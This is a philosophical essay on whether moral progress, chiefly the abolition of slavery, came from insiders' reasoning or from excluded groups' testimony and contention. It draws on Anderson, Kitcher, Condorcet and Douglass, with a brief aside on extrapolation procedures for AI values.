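# Inclusion of Excluded Voices as the Mechanism of Moral Progress

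## The question and the ideas it depends on

Philosophers writing about moral progress cite the abolition of slavery more often than any other example. The philosopher Julia Hermann, in Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, suggests that if abolition was not moral progress, then nothing is. The British government abolished the transatlantic slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself, across most of the empire, in 1833. Anthis and Anthis (2017) try to identify the causes of both decisions in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*. Most of Latin America freed its slaves before the United States did. Today the slave trade is illegal in every country, and hardly anyone would defend it in public.

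The change is puzzling because the moral objection was old. In an interview, Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown points out that almost every religious and ethical system had described slavery as in some way against nature. People then found reasons why a particular group deserved enslavement, or why a particular system was better than the last. According to the Open University, an organised critique appeared in Britain only with the Quaker John Woolman and his associates, and the best-known British movement dates from the 1780s. John Newton, who captained slave ships before he became a clergyman, was devout but had no scruples about the trade while he was in it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to regard it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

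Did the people in power reflect better than their predecessors, or did someone make them listen to people they had been ignoring? Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, gives the first answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* reports his view that much of the improvement in morality came from people using reason to step back from custom, selfish desire and group loyalty until they saw that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. Elizabeth Anderson, a pragmatist philosopher in the tradition of John Dewey, gives something close to the second. She argues that the powerful seldom correct their own moral errors until the people they harm disrupt ordinary life. Newton's case is consistent with either answer. Other people's protest changed him, but many of the protesters he met were probably British campaigners rather than enslaved Africans. While they campaigned,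 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue were making their own revolution (1791–1804), which ended in the republic of Haiti.

Insiders are the people whose claims already count in a society's moral deliberation. An excluded group is people who live under the society's norms, or are harmed by them, and whose complaints insiders ignore or never hear. In the case of abolition, everyone agrees that insiders did some reasoning and that enslaved people resisted. The dispute is over whether insiders would have reached the same reasoning without the resistance and testimony of enslaved people, and if so, how much later.

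### What counts as moral progress

Moral progress is a change in a society's moral beliefs, norms or practices that is an improvement from the moral standpoint. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer describes the core idea as things improving, morally speaking. He warns against including more in the definition, because claims about what the improvement consists in, such as less suffering or more respect for human dignity, are moral claims that must be established by argument rather than by definition.

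Some philosophers make the cause of a change part of what "moral progress" means. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), ask the reader to imagine that deadly infections had declined because a natural change in the environment wiped out the microbes. That would be very good, but it would be odd to call it moral progress. Their harder case is from 212, when the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to the free men of the empire, possibly to quiet unrest, raise more tax or find more soldiers. Buchanan and Powell reserve the fullest sense of "moral progress" for changes that improve people's moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and moral motivation, or that come about through the use of those capacities. A purely strategic edict would fall short of that sense. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, call this a narrow conception and contrast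 it with a broad one, on which any morally desirable change qualifies. Sauer prefers the broad one. If new institutions reliably get people to behave better, he sees no reason to withhold the name merely because the motives were mixed.

For the question about abolition, it is safer to define moral progress without referring to its causes. If only changes that came from moral reasoning counted, reasoning would be among the causes of every case by definition, and the case of a parliament that freed its slaves because it feared the next revolt would be excluded from the evidence. A definition that counted only changes which everyone affected had discussed together would instead bias the result toward inclusion.

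Causes can still be evidence that a change was an improvement. *Whither Moral Progress?* raises the worry that people who measure the past only by its distance from their present beliefs would see steady progress even if their society's morals had changed at random. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) make the related observation that an architect who alters a plan at random and happens to end up with a better house has not made progress in designing it. To avoid assuming that present opinion is right, Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, looks at how a society came to change its norms. If it did so by learning, whether by reducing bias or by trying out new arrangements and seeing how people fared, that is some reason to trust the outcome. On this test, knowing what produced abolition would also help in judging later changes whose merits people still dispute.

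Three cases recur in this literature, and Kitcher (2022), in *A method for moral progress*, builds his account on them:

- The abolition of chattel slavery ended a system in which the law treated some human beings as the property of others.
- The expansion of women's rights and opportunities gave women the vote, which almost no country allowed them two centuries ago, and opened much of the work and education that men had kept for themselves.
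- The acceptance of same-sex love turned what many societies had punished as a crime into a relationship that some of them now protect in law.

None of the three is finished, as Sauer notes of the emancipation of women and of gay rights. They also differ in ways that could matter. In *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, an exchange with Hermann published by Justice Everywhere, Kitcher treats abolition and the emancipation of women as needlessly slow, and gay rights as a notable exception for its speed. Sauer and colleagues also classify gay rights differently. In much of that change, people stopped regarding something harmless as wrong, whereas abolition required them to extend moral standing to people who had lacked it.

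The three standard cases are a slightly biased sample, because in each one the excluded people could speak for themselves once anyone would listen. Buchanan and Powell's longer list of improvements includes the better treatment of some non-human animals, which cannot complain in words, and the end of the cruellest punishments. A theory that fits the three standard cases may not fit these improvements.

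### Interests, representation and voice

"Including" a group can mean several things, and arguments about moral progress go wrong when they switch between them. An insider can consider the group's interests without consulting its members, by asking how a rule affects them. Someone can represent the group by speaking on its behalf to those who decide, with or without its permission. Or its members can speak for themselves, choosing which complaints to raise and saying when they think their representatives are wrong.

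Slavery supplies an example of each. The French philosopher Condorcet considered the interests of enslaved people and concluded that slavery violated their rights. But because he feared economic collapse and the ruin of the slaveholders, he recommended abolishing it so gradually that most people born into slavery in his day would have stayed enslaved for decades. Yet he wanted equal rights for women at once. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview on the podcast Examining Ethics, Anderson takes this contrast as a sign of bias. The contrast suggests bias, though a defender of Condorcet could answer that votes for women threatened nobody with bankruptcy. Either way, Condorcet considered the interests of enslaved people but decided for himself how much those interests counted.

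American slaveholders went further and claimed to speak for the people they owned. They argued in many volumes that slaves were content and better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. By escaping, enslaved people made a claim without being invited to speak. Anderson calls such disruptive claim-making contention, a term that also covers petitions, boycotts, strikes and revolts. Testimony, the more familiar kind of voice, is what people say about their own treatment, interests and demands to give others a reason to change their minds. Fugitives who published accounts of their enslavement engaged in both contention and testimony.

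Some excluded groups cannot speak for themselves. Kitcher wants moral discussion of climate change to include the perspectives of future generations, but the unborn can take part only through living people who imagine what they would say. Animals and very young children also depend on others to represent them, well or badly. An account of moral progress that required voice in every case would have to say either that nobody can make moral progress on behalf of these groups or that some substitute for voice is enough.

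### What inclusion might contribute

If hearing from an excluded group does help a society improve its morals, it might do so in at least four ways, and an author who defends "inclusion" may mean any of them.

Including excluded voices might supply information. Insiders may not know what a practice is like for those who undergo it, or may hold false beliefs about it. Slaveholders, for example, believed or claimed to believe that the people enslaved on plantations were content.

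Including excluded voices might correct bias. Powerful people tend to approve of rules that suit them, even when they have the facts, and criticism from the people those rules burden can counteract that tendency. Anderson compares this to blinding in a drug trial, which protects researchers from their own wishful thinking but doesn't guarantee that they get the right answer.

Inclusion might force insiders to pay attention to a wrong. They can more or less know that a practice is wrong and still never act to change it. Anderson's example is the segregated American South, where officials would have been content to let people talk indefinitely, until boycotts and mass protest made it impossible to carry on as before.

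Or agreement might be part of what makes a norm valid. Anderson holds a version of contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on principles that people can will together. Kitcher similarly considers a solution to a moral problem justified when everyone affected would endorse it in a well-informed, mutually sympathetic discussion.

Including excluded people can supply information, correct bias and force attention, but each of these could in principle be achieved another way. A good enough novel or survey might inform insiders as well as a witness could. A reasoner with no stake in the outcome might need no correction, and a financial crisis could get a parliament's attention. But if agreement helps to make a norm valid, inclusion is more than a means, because insiders who leave people out are missing part of what would make their conclusion right, no matter how well they reason.

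What people would agree to may still differ from what they have agreed to. If a norm's validity depends on what excluded people would endorse, an insider may hope to work that out without asking them, and what they actually say is again only evidence, though perhaps the best available. If validity depends on their actual assent, nobody else can give it for them. Anderson leans towards asking, because what people can accept is partly an empirical matter, and philosophers are too few and too unrepresentative of humanity to be well placed to know it. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) adds that systematic moral biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help to design and interpret the social experiments that test a norm.

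### Idealization

Idealizing people is an attempt to work out what they would say without waiting for them to say it. It means asking what they would want or believe if they had more information, reasoned better and were less biased. Doctors do something similar on a small scale. When a patient refuses a drug because of a false rumour about its side effects, her doctor may ask what she would choose if she knew the rumour was false, and consider that choice closer to what she really wants. Kitcher's well-informed discussion is also an idealization, but of a conversation among many people rather than of one person's beliefs.

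An extrapolation procedure applies the idea to a set of people, called the extrapolation base. It works out what each person would want after idealization and combines the results into a guide for action. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He suggests that a very advanced AI should do what existing humans would want if they knew more and thought better, wherever most of them would want the same thing.

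History is relevant to such procedures because moral progress is the closest thing we have to a record of what happens when people's values improve. A procedure run in 1780 might have included only British merchants and members of Parliament. If Singer is right about how progress happens, leaving out the enslaved need not have made its result wrong. Given the facts and enough time to make their principles consistent, the idealized merchants would have seen that the interests of the enslaved counted as much as their own.

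If progress depended on hearing from the enslaved, the outcome is harder to predict. Extra reflection might have produced only more ingenious excuses of the kind Brown describes. A defender of the procedure would answer that idealization removes bias by definition and can add any missing testimony. But someone would still have to specify what counts as bias and what the missing witnesses would have said. Anderson is doubtful about such exercises. She observes that people often regret real decisions they deliberated about carefully once they see the results, and she expects simulated deliberation to be even less reliable.

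The role of force raises a different difficulty. If slaveholding societies gave up slavery mainly because revolts and boycotts made it expensive, then a procedure that supplies only information and better reasoning would leave out the main cause of the change.

The obvious repair is to enlarge the base to include the enslaved, but this can mean two things. They could be counted, meaning their wishes are added to the total, or heard, meaning other people consider what they say when reflecting on their own views. A procedure could count every enslaved person in the empire and still idealize each merchant separately, so that no merchant ever had to respond to anything an enslaved person said.

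## How power distorts moral judgment: Anderson on slavery

Anderson wants excluded people to speak for themselves because she thinks people with unaccountable power over others come to confuse what they want with what is right. She developed this idea in lectures and papers on the abolition of slavery, most of them from 2013 to 2016. In her view, the powerful don't correct this bias by arguing among themselves, because it has already shaped the premises they argue from. The people they dominate can correct it, at least in part, by contention. They can make their claims impossible to ignore, and by acting on those claims they can show abilities the powerful had denied they had.

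### Confusing what one wants with what is right

Power is unaccountable when the people who hold it don't have to answer to the people they hold it over. Drawing on Dewey's psychology, Anderson argues that people with such power find it extraordinarily hard to tell a desire from a duty, as Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. Someone who wants a favour from an equal has to ask, and if the equal refuses, he learns that wanting the favour did not entitle him to it. A master seldom learns this, because people seldom refuse him and he can punish anyone who does.

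When a selfish desire conflicts with a moral belief, people distort the facts or the principle until the duty seems less demanding or seems not to apply, often without noticing. Groups do this too. Anderson calls it "authoritarian moral inquiry" when a privileged group settles moral questions by itself and imposes the answers on everyone else.

The bias also leads people to dismiss evidence that could correct it. In *The epistemology of justice*, Anderson argues that unjust institutions survive partly because motivated reasoning, ideology and epistemic injustice entrench a distorted picture of the world. Epistemic injustice is, roughly, the habit of discounting what people say because of who they are. A planter who dismisses what enslaved people tell him about their lives ignores the best evidence against his belief that they are content.

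One can accept that slaveholders reasoned badly and still doubt that power was the cause. Some may have simply repeated what they learned growing up among other slaveholders. Tam thinks a group's expectations of its members can override moral reasons even when nobody has made a moral mistake. In a slaveholding society, custom and self-interest both favored slavery, so it is hard to separate their effects using the slaveholders' own record.

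### Arguments that slaveholders could accept

White abolitionists argued against slavery using methods that moral philosophers still use. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson argues that these methods largely failed to persuade defenders of slavery.

Slaveholders could accept the Golden Rule, which is to treat others as you would want them to treat you, and still dispute how it applied. A sensible version of the rule is to treat others as you would reasonably want to be treated in their position, with their needs and abilities. Otherwise, a judge would have to release a burglar because the judge would want to be released in his place, and parents would have to let a four-year-old decide about medicine. A slaveholder who believed that Black people could not manage their own lives could apply this sensible version with a clear conscience and conclude that in their place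 he would want a kind master.

In May 1791, the French Assembly wrote the comparison with children into policy. Bergès recounts in *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet's Childhood Argument* that it accepted a text describing the enslaved as "in a state of prolonged minority" and putting them under the protection of "family government". This gave the master the role of a father whose children would never grow up.

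One way to apply the rule is to imagine the roles reversed. The slaveholder pictures himself on the auction block, or pictures a buyer leading away his daughter. But how people imagine another life depends on what they already believe about the person living it. A slaveholder could admit that he would suffer terribly as a slave and attribute this to his education and habit of command, which the people he enslaved did not share. Or he could imagine himself with the character he ascribed to them, and find the life bearable.

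Defenders of slavery could also ask their critics to imagine themselves in someone else's place. The Prindle Institute for Ethics associates the writer George Fitzhugh with the claim that slaves were better off than free workers. Anyone who accepted that claim could ask a Northern abolitionist to imagine being a mill hand whose employer had dismissed him in a recession.

Reflective equilibrium, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, means adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit. Someone who believes that promises are binding, but also that nobody has to keep a promise to help with a murder, must revise one of those beliefs. The method has no fixed starting point. Anderson objects that the beliefs white people on both sides of the slavery debate shared did not clearly favour abolition. Many treated the Bible, which contains rules for slaveholding,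 as an authority. They thought it natural for some people to command and others to obey. Racist beliefs were common among white abolitionists as well as slaveholders.

A slaveholder could correct a good deal without freeing anyone. Christianity Today's *An Uncertain Trumpet* describes a Southern belief that slavery was far more Christian than free labour, but that slavery as Southerners practised it needed radical reform. Pastors pressed slaveholders to make the reforms. James Thornwell, one of the most forceful critics of free labour among them, was reportedly drafting a plan for gradual emancipation as the Union broke up, but his aim was to prevent disunion. These people did examine their consciences, but the wrongs they found were mostly cruelty and neglect, which an owner could put right while still owning slaves.

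A defender of the methods can point out that each of these escapes depends on a false belief, usually about what Black people were capable of or content with, and that the Golden Rule would have worked if the slaveholder had believed the truth. Anderson can agree, but she argues that power kept the false belief in place because the people best able to refute it were those whose testimony counted least. She and the defender then disagree about whether anything short of contention could have corrected such beliefs.

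The slaveholders are also weak evidence that moral argument achieved little, because they had more to lose than any other audience. A sermon that failed to persuade them may have moved Ohio farmers who owned no slaves. Slaveholders in one country are also a narrow sample for judging methods that people use everywhere.

### Condorcet's timetable

Condorcet is a better test of whether reflection is enough, because he hated slavery. In the book he published in 1781, as Bergès shows, he called it a crime and held that nobody owed slaveholders compensation for losing their slaves. He then proposed to free people on this schedule:

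- Children born after the law passed would go free at 35.
- Those under 15 when it passed would go free at 40.
- Anyone older would choose, on reaching 50, between staying with the master and moving to an institution that would feed them.

He estimated that ending lifelong slavery would take fifty years. He assumed that Black men lived to 65. Bergès doubts that many people on the plantations of Saint-Domingue would have lived long enough to benefit.

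The host of Examining Ethics attributes the delay to fear for the economy and for slaveholders' fortunes, but Condorcet's book gives other reasons. He thought that slavery had stunted the enslaved until they were like children, unable to provide for themselves and liable to take revenge or turn to banditry. He also feared that masters could take back the huts, clothes and tools that the law counted as theirs, and might beat pregnant women whose babies would no longer be worth anything to them. Tam, summarising Anderson's published paper, likewise says that Condorcet did not base his case on economics, although the collapse of the plantations was among the disasters he imagined.

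This reading suits Anderson's argument better. Condorcet had the right principle and no sympathy for planters, but he imagined the facts, and those imagined facts kept people enslaved for decades. If he had been protecting planters' fortunes, he would have been weighing one set of interests against another, however badly. Anderson blames his error on his privilege and his isolation from the people he was writing about. His forecast was an exercise in simulated deliberation, which she distrusts in general.

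Condorcet's essay on women's rights, published nine years later, shows that he was capable of a better argument. When opponents said that women did not act on reason, he replied that they acted on their own reason, and that the law had given them different interests from men's. Bergès points out that he could have given the same reply about enslaved people. Someone at the mercy of a man with a whip has good reason to seem childlike and helpless. Condorcet never made that argument, and she finds no sign in his later writings that he changed his mind.

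Bergès suggests that Condorcet was comparing two groups in very different positions. The women he wrote about were highly educated and came from the privileged classes. He addressed enslaved people in a preface, where he told them that they would never read it. In 1791 Thomas Jefferson wrote to him about Benjamin Banneker, a Black mathematician, but the letter may never have arrived.

Condorcet compared planters to horse owners who think their animals are well treated because the animals cannot complain in human language. He saw that white people were deciding among themselves whether the enslaved were happy, but he does not seem to have noticed that he was doing the same when he decided that the enslaved were not ready for freedom. Bergès observes that if destitution was the worry, the enslaved could at least have chosen for themselves whether to risk it.

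However, two free white women saw the flaw in his reasoning without waiting for a revolt. Elizabeth Heyrick, an English abolitionist, wrote in 1824 that one might as well keep a gasping man in a plague house until he had learned to enjoy fresh air. Olympe de Gouges, who moved in the same circles as Condorcet, had educated herself and doubted that the enslaved needed any schooling for liberty. Anderson could reply that women were also excluded from politics, and so were less inclined to assume that the uneducated needed a guardian. But that reply makes the excluded group's own testimony less essential than some of her statements suggest.

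### From pity to equal standing

White abolitionists tended to describe the wrong of slavery as cruelty and deprivation, which implied that white people owed the enslaved sympathy and protection. According to Tam's summary of Anderson, Black abolitionists corrected them, arguing that Black people were worthy of freedom and dignity and demanding full legal and political rights.

This changed what would count as putting slavery right. A gentler master, or a period of guardianship such as Condorcet's, might cure cruelty, but kindness would not help if the trouble was that one person had the standing of a dependant and another the standing of a citizen. In an 1865 address, "What the Black Man Wants", Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, complained that white sympathisers always showed more benevolence than justice, and said he was asking for justice.

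Douglass's address did not settle what justice required of later generations. Turner (2018), in *Douglass and Political Judgment*, notes that Justice Clarence Thomas quoted it in 2003 at the start of his dissent from a Supreme Court decision upholding a limited use of affirmative action.

Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, counts litigation as contention, along with protest and revolution. She thinks the powerful can learn things from contention that they can't learn from argument alone. Contention disrupts their lives enough that they have to respond to a claim they would otherwise dismiss, and it provides evidence they find harder to discount. Slaveholders could refuse to believe a Black man who said he was fit for freedom, but it was harder to keep believing he was helpless after he had escaped and organised his own life, or served as a soldier.

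Enslaved people had a claim to freedom whether or not they fought. By fighting, they undermined a false belief that others had used to deny that claim. Anderson's argument about military service does not depend on people having to earn their rights by risking their lives.

On Anderson's account, smaller acts of resistance also worked. Enslaved people in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and defended themselves against violent masters. The authorities noticed the abuses behind the unrest and made concessions, including free Saturday afternoons and a right to lodge formal complaints. A frightened official could have granted these without changing his mind, so they are better evidence that resistance worked than that anyone learned from it. Condorcet had predicted vengeful mobs, and resistance could also confirm that prejudice, since a reader who shared his fears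 might have taken any uprising as proof.

Where the powerful already know and trust members of the excluded group, changing their minds may take much less disruption. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, credits much of the rapid change in attitudes toward gay people to the coming-out movement, through which relatives, neighbours and colleagues discovered that someone they had long relied on was gay. One example in the interview is Lewis Powell, a Supreme Court justice who told a trusted clerk that he knew no gay people. The clerk was gay but had never told him.

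### What free labour meant

Emancipation did not settle what a free person could refuse to do. Foner, in *Meaning of Freedom in the Age of Emancipation*, describes freedom as something people have always fought over, with no fixed definition. Anderson treats the societies that emerged from slavery as experiments in living, which test a norm by showing how people fare and respond when it is put into practice. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with systems of free labour, and in each, freed people contested the terms.

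In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, Toussaint Louverture used soldiers to keep freed people working on the plantations, though many wanted their own plots. In Jamaica, the law that ended slavery bound most freed adults to unpaid "apprenticeship" under their former owners until 1838. After that, many left the estates or bargained over wages and rents. In the American South after the Civil War, planters wanted supervised work gangs, while freed families wanted land. This conflict led to sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot in return for part of the crop.

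White observers often took these experiments as a test of whether Black people would work without compulsion. When production fell and freed people refused to work long hours, even white abolitionists saw signs of laziness or incapacity. Tam reports Anderson's different explanation, which is that freed people were recovering from injuries and exhaustion and wanted time with their families. Many switched from sugar to crops they could eat. They were also acting on an ideal that white republicans professed, that a free man is his own boss, but the white observers failed to recognise it when Black farmers practised it.

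So the two sides could agree about the hours worked and the size of the harvest but disagree about whether the experiment had succeeded. British travellers in Nova Scotia, for instance, presented the Black communities there as experiments in free labour, and most shaped their observations into an argument against emancipation in the West Indies. An observer who measures only sugar production will judge a family's successful farm a failure, which is why Anderson wants everyone affected to help design and interpret such experiments.

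Anderson concludes that in all these societies the participation of freed people produced more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have, and partly corrected racist perceptions. We can't observe what the abolitionists would have set up on their own, but some of them left plans, and Condorcet's timetable makes the comparison believable. Whether more freedom was a better result is a separate question, and a planter would have said it was worse. To overrule him, Anderson has to rely on her contractualism, which requires a labour system to be acceptable to the people who work under it. The experiments could show that freed people rejected plantation discipline, but could not prove that this mattered to someone who thought it irrelevant.

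Toussaint's conduct fits Anderson's account of how power biases moral judgment rather well. He was born into slavery, and once in power he told other freed people what their freedom consisted of. He also needed export revenue to defend the colony, so bias is not the only possible explanation. But if Anderson is right, unaccountable power distorts moral judgment even in people who have suffered under it.

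### Judging a change by how it came about

Anderson's test of moral progress is meant to work for someone who does not already know which side was right. Similarly, in a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who has received the drug, so a doctor who hopes it works doesn't know which patients to score generously. We can trust her result more than her unblinded opinion even before anyone knows whether the drug works.

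In the same way, Anderson thinks that if a society changes its norms after a process that counteracts the bias of the powerful, we should have more confidence in the new norms than in the old ones. She doesn't claim that the process makes the new norms correct, and a society that has corrected one bias may still have others. In the case of abolition, the test gives us a reason, beyond repeating that slavery is wrong, to trust our present view of slavery over the view of 1700.

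The analogy is limited because blinding keeps an interested party ignorant, whereas contention brings in a second interested party. That makes contention more like a court case than a drug trial. Freed people had their own wishes about how free labour should work, and two partial views do not automatically add up to an impartial one. The likeliest reply is that the bias Anderson fears comes from power that nobody can check, which the subordinated don't have. This reply is reasonable while they remain subordinate, but less reassuring once they win.

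Not every movement that confronts the powerful leads to moral learning. According to Anderson, British abolitionists invented the modern social movement, with its local chapters, petitions, slogans, book tours and report cards on legislators. Cushing remarks in his 2014 interview that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, now uses the same methods, and Anderson agrees that social movements are not inherently progressive. She suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power, meaning that it corrects the moral biases of the powerful.

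To apply that test, one has to know who the powerful are. This is easy for slavery, because one can see who held power on a plantation without a theory of justice. It is harder when each side considers itself the underdog. In the same interview Anderson discusses the Tea Party, the American conservative movement that arose around 2009. She sympathises with its anger at favours for big business, but judges that its members were in an "epistemic bubble" and heard too little from people unlike themselves. Its members would presumably have said that they were the ones speaking truth to power. Her verdict may well be correct, but it requires judging how well they listened, and their opponents are not neutral on that.

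The test also does not help with groups that cannot protest, such as animals. Tam doubts that even the British campaign against the slave trade passes the test, since enslaved people took little direct part in it.

### Dewey's method and social movements as inquiry

The general method comes from Dewey, who, as Anderson explains it, gave up looking for moral principles true in every possible world and set out to improve the ones people already have. Inquirers begin with their current norms and find out how those norms affect everyone living under them. If some people find the results unacceptable, the inquirers try something else and look again. Throughout, they check themselves for bias, as scientists do. Anderson's history of slavery gives a reason why inquirers who hold power can't carry out these steps alone. They misjudge how their norms affect other people and are bad at detecting their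 own bias.

In *Making Space for Justice* (2022), Moody-Adams builds on Dewey in a different way. Dewey denied philosophers any special authority over questions of justice, and she looks for moral knowledge in social movements, from the abolitionists to Black Lives Matter, whose work she calls engaged moral inquiry. On her view, injustice has features that nobody can deduce from a theory of the just society, and people can learn about them only by looking closely at how injustice is experienced. Movements also name wrongs that had no name. Writers of slave narratives did something similar by giving readers an account of slavery to set against the owners' version.

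If she is right, insiders have to overcome more than bias. A perfectly fair-minded legislator could still lack the words and examples needed to recognise a wrong, because the people who suffered it had not yet worked them out.

The main moral lesson Moody-Adams draws from these movements is that justice requires "humane regard", which combines respect for people with compassionate concern for their suffering. This is compatible with Douglass's call for justice in place of benevolence, because he was objecting to benevolence without respect, which Moody-Adams would also reject. She also gives insiders a role in the movements' division of labour, in which some people march, strike or boycott while philosophers, historians, religious thinkers and artists contribute criticism.

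She also separates progressive movements from regressive ones, which often begin as a backlash and draw on panic and hostility to foreigners. By her criterion, which is more definite than Anderson's, a movement that seeks to narrow the circle of people to whom society shows humane regard is regressive, however oppressed its members feel. But an opponent who disagrees about who belongs in that circle will not accept the criterion as neutral, and Anderson hoped to gain neutrality by looking at the process.

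## Kitcher's ideal conversation and its two obstacles

Anderson and Moody-Adams look for moral knowledge in movements that had to fight for a hearing. Philip Kitcher, who also takes his lead from Dewey, wants future generations to have to fight less. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he returns to the three standard cases and tries to work out a method that could have brought about those changes sooner. Douglass said that without struggle there is no progress. In *Naturalising Kant* (2022), Kitcher agrees that this was true of the world Douglass knew, but hopes that better methods and institutions will make it out of date.

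Kitcher's model is the law. Before there were courts, people who thought someone had harmed them gathered allies and took revenge. Courts can be slow, ignorant or corrupt, but even the early ones tended to work better than revenge. Kitcher wants something similar for moral complaints, so that people who suffer under a rule have somewhere to take their grievance.

### Progress without a destination

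Kitcher thinks societies make moral progress by solving the problems they have now, which he calls pragmatic progress. He rejects the picture, common among philosophers, of moral progress as the discovery of moral truths that were there all along. *Progresso morale ed evoluzione* (Testini, 2024) quotes his analogy between a society and a student pianist. The student plainly gets better by overcoming her present difficulties, although there is no Ideal Pianist whom she is coming to resemble. Similarly, two societies that start with different problems can both improve without becoming more alike.

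This requires an account of what a moral problem is, and Kitcher bases his on a story about how morality began. Early humans lived in small bands and depended on one another, but they were only partly responsive to what other members needed or wanted. On his account, they invented moral rules to make up for this. Morality is therefore a kind of social technology, and people improve it when they become more responsive to one another.

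The story also explains why Kitcher wants a conversation. Immanuel Kant imagined all rational beings as joint lawmakers in a "kingdom of ends". But since perfectly rational lawmakers would all choose the same laws, any one of them could make them alone. Kitcher keeps the joint lawmaking but drops the assumption that the lawmakers are interchangeable. Real people want different things, so they have to work out their rules together.

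He also doubts that Kant's better-known tests, such as asking whether everyone could act on the same principle, could have settled the argument over slavery. A slaveholder could pass them by sorting people into kinds and applying the principle within each kind. Anderson found the same weakness in the Golden Rule.

### From a complaint to a new rule

Kitcher calls his method democratic contractualism. Kellogg (2022) lists its eleven principles in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*. Suppose, for example, that medical schools admit only men and some women resent this.

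1. Their resentment is enough to raise the question. A situation is provisionally problematic if any person or group resents the fact that accepted morality permits it.
2. Since no society can look into everything at once, people rank complaints by urgency, which depends on how much relief would follow if a complaint proved justified. They may not investigate one complaint and pass over another that everyone in a fair discussion would rank higher.
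3. They ask whether the women are right to object. The rule is a real problem if an ideal conversation about it would end in that conclusion.
4. They propose remedies and try them out. A remedy is justified if the participants in an ideal conversation would endorse the move from the old situation to the new one.
5. They keep the result under review. The change counts as progress only if people would go on keeping it through an indefinitely long series of further justified changes.

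The ideal conversation must meet three conditions. It must include the perspectives of everyone with a stake in the matter. Participants may rely only on claims consistent with the best information available. They must also be "mutually engaged", meaning they treat one another as equals, try sympathetically to see the matter as the others see it, and look for an outcome everyone can accept.

The test is what an ideal conversation would conclude, and actual discussion is only evidence of that. A parliament's vote to open the medical schools doesn't show that the old rule was wrong, because the debate may have been nothing like an ideal conversation. The last step is even harder to confirm, since nobody can observe an indefinitely long series of changes. If a society has kept a reform for two centuries, that is good evidence of progress but doesn't prove it.

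Under Kitcher's wording, a man could also speak for the women with no woman present. Kitcher has to let others speak for future generations, but he plainly prefers that affected people who are alive and able to attend do so. In the conversation published by Justice Everywhere, he calls President Macron's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start and says he would like to see similar bodies all over the world, which would then talk to each other.

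### Complaints that nobody hears

The philosopher William James expected "the cries of the wounded" to save moral philosophers from error. Kitcher thinks James was too optimistic, because in all three of Kitcher's cases people cried out and others ignored them. Kitcher calls this obstacle exclusion.

The obvious remedy is to invite the excluded people into the conversation, but insiders usually think they have a reason not to. Some opponents of votes for women said women were too delicate for politics. A man who believed this could listen kindly to a suffragist and still give no weight to what she said.

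Kitcher's eleventh principle deals with this move. If someone uses a claim about what sort of life suits a group to justify withholding sympathy from its complaints, the others must open a separate inquiry into that claim. So a man who says that women are too delicate to vote must defend the claim about delicacy before using it. The principle would have applied to the slaveholders whose use of the Golden Rule rested on such a claim. But Anderson would ask who conducts the inquiry. If their power has already biased the investigators, they may examine the claim sincerely and still conclude that it is true.

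### When nobody complains

James also assumed that the wounded cry out. Suppose the women in the example had never resented the medical schools' rule, because they had grown up believing, as their fathers and husbands did, that medicine was for men. Considerate men ask them whether they want anything changed, and they say no. Everyone has had a say and been sympathetic, but the rule stays. Kitcher concedes that sympathetic men in this position could understandably conclude that nothing was wrong.

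Kitcher calls the women's condition false consciousness. *Problems of False Consciousness* (Kitcher, 2021) starts from "ideals of the self", which are answers to the question of how to live, such as being a scholar or being a devoted mother. False consciousness arises when a community reserves some of these ideals for one group, members of another group could benefit from pursuing them, and at least some of those members accept that the ideals are not for them. In the extreme case, everyone accepts this and nobody complains.

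Philosophers use the related term "adaptive preference" for a desire that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. A woman with an adaptive preference may not want to be a doctor, while a woman under false consciousness may badly want to be one but feel ashamed of it, so neither is likely to file a complaint.

The diagnosis is easy to overuse. Kitcher says that enslaved people acquiesced in their inferior status, which may have been true of some. But the escapes and broken tools that Anderson describes suggest that many saw their condition clearly and kept quiet because speaking was dangerous. Exclusion caused their silence, and a safe place to complain would have ended it.

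People may also be silent because a restriction does not yet hurt them in the way it later will. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, argues that women's frustration grew in the twentieth century partly because cities expanded, war took men out of the workforce and offices needed clerks. These changes let women exercise new forms of independence, and the old division of labour became oppressive in a new way. If he is right, some of their grandmothers were silent because the old rules denied them fewer opportunities, not because they were deceived about their interests.

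As a remedy, Kitcher's tenth principle requires societies to review periodically whether they can justify closing some ideals of the self to some groups, even if nobody has objected. Reviewers prioritise restrictions by estimating how much suffering and confinement each would be causing if its usual defence were wrong. To test that defence, Kitcher recommends social experiments like those John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor proposed to challenge Victorian assumptions about women. For example, a few women would study medicine, and everyone would see how they did and what they thought of the life.

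### Who decides that contented people are mistaken?

A periodic review could become a way for outsiders to tell women what they really want. Kitcher's proposal partly guards against this because his reviewers examine restrictions. If they lift one, a woman who is happy at home can still stay there. Justifying a new arrangement also requires considering the perspectives of people affected by both the old situation and the new one. The views of the first women doctors would therefore count in judging whether the change was good, as would those of women who never wanted it.

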